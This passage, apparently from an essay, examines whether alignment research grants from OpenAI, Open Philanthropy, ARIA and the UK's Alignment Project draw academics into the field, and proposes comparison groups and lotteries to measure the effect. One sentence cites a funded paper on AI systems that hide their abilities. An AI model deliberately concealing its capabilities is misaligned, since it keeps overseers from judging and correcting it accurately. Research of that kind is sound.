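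OpenAI also offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million for research on aligning AI systems more capable than people. University of Oxford (2024) reports that one grant went to a team led by Philip Torr, a professor of computer vision, to study mechanistic interpretability. For a vision researcher, this is a change of method and possibly of research question.

Funders have also supported theorists. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.65 million over three years for Scott Aaronson's work on AI safety and computational complexity, according to Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin*. Aaronson had already spent two years working on safety at OpenAI, so the grant didn't introduce him to the subject. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is using part of a £59 million programme to fund nine teams developing mathematical guarantees of safety, according to the University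 of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

Workshops cost less and act earlier, by letting researchers hear the case for alignment and meet people who work on it. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, runs alignment workshops for academics and company researchers and publishes many of the talks. In one talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) said that she had come to alignment through robotics and was now moving to industry. Two of her former students in the audience already ran their own alignment groups. An attendance figure would include all three among the academics the event had reached, although none needed persuading.

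No study seems to have tracked whether these workshops' attendees changed what they worked on. The closest evidence is Gates's follow-up, in which 15% of interviewees reported taking new action several months after a conversation about AI risk. That percentage may not apply to workshops, since people who accept an invitation to one are probably more interested to begin with.

### Why a grant isn't a conversion

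Anyone who accepts an alignment grant will work on alignment for a while. The Alignment Project's awardees have had their grants for less than a year, and the announced projects run for one or two years. What they work on after 2028 will be better evidence of whether recruiting them had a lasting effect.

Papers supported by the Alignment Project have started to appear. Bergemann and colleagues thank the project for its support in their September 2026 paper on AI systems that hide their abilities. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), from the same month, acknowledges both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Neither funder was solely responsible for that paper, and several organisations that back the Alignment Project also make their own grants, so adding up funders' successes would count some people twice.

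Some projects may also be existing work relabelled as alignment research. Silverstein and Ganguli will study an optimiser (a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters) that Silverstein had already developed with De Luca. Testing whether it trains large models faster would be ordinary machine learning research. They also plan to test whether it can steer training towards aligned solutions when misaligned ones are simpler, which is an alignment question. If the project ended after the speed tests, its leaders would have published useful work but done little alignment research.

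Jiang's project is easier to defend because it meets a need that NLP's benchmarks do not. Jiang will use standard statistical tools to estimate the probability of rare language model failures that ordinary testing would never find. Kahn's simulated physics data are harder to classify, because they could help explain how models generalise without bearing directly on whether a model does what its developers intend.

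Funders also rarely know what would have happened without them. UK AISI's separate Challenge Fund asks for research that wouldn't happen without its money and requires progress reports (UK AI Security Institute, *Grants*). But applicants have an incentive to say they need the money, and progress reports cover the project, not the researcher's later career.

### How to measure the effect

The best available comparison group is the 41 shortlisted applicants whom the Alignment Project rejected. They were interested in alignment and had passed a first selection, so they resemble the winners much more closely than other academics do.

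Suppose, with invented numbers, that two years after the grants end, 40 of the 60 funded leaders still work mainly on alignment, as do 20 of the 41 unfunded ones. If the funded leaders would have matched the unfunded group's 49% rate without the grants, about 29 of them would have been working on alignment. The grants would then have added about 11 people, rather than the 40 a funder would claim by looking only at the funded group. The cost would be roughly £2.5 million per person added, although the money would also have bought research.

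Even that gain of 18 percentage points could be chance. Its margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.67\times0.33}{60}+\frac{0.49\times0.51}{41}}\approx 0.19$$

or 19 points either way. Leaving out people who already worked on alignment would make the groups smaller and the margin wider. Several rounds of grants would narrow it, which is another reason to regret the missing second round.

The two groups may also differ in more than funding, since the winners presumably wrote better proposals and may have been more committed. A lottery would remove those differences. Reviewers could reject the weak proposals, fund the very best, and draw lots among those they can't confidently separate. The British Academy has used partial randomisation for its small research grants.

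The funder would need a record of each applicant's work from before the grant, or it couldn't separate newcomers from people already working on alignment. To check whether researchers had just relabelled their existing work, someone could give readers one paper from before the grant and one from after it, with acknowledgements removed, and ask whether the research question had changed. The follow-up should include the students and postdocs on each project, since they are more likely than a tenured professor to change fields.

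To compare subfields, a funder would also have to publish applications, awards and later careers by discipline. If many economists applied but few won, the obstacle would be the number of grants or the quality of the proposals. If few applied, the obstacle would be that too few had heard of the fund or wanted to take part. UK AISI's 800 applications presumably contain most of the information it would need to report applications and awards by discipline.
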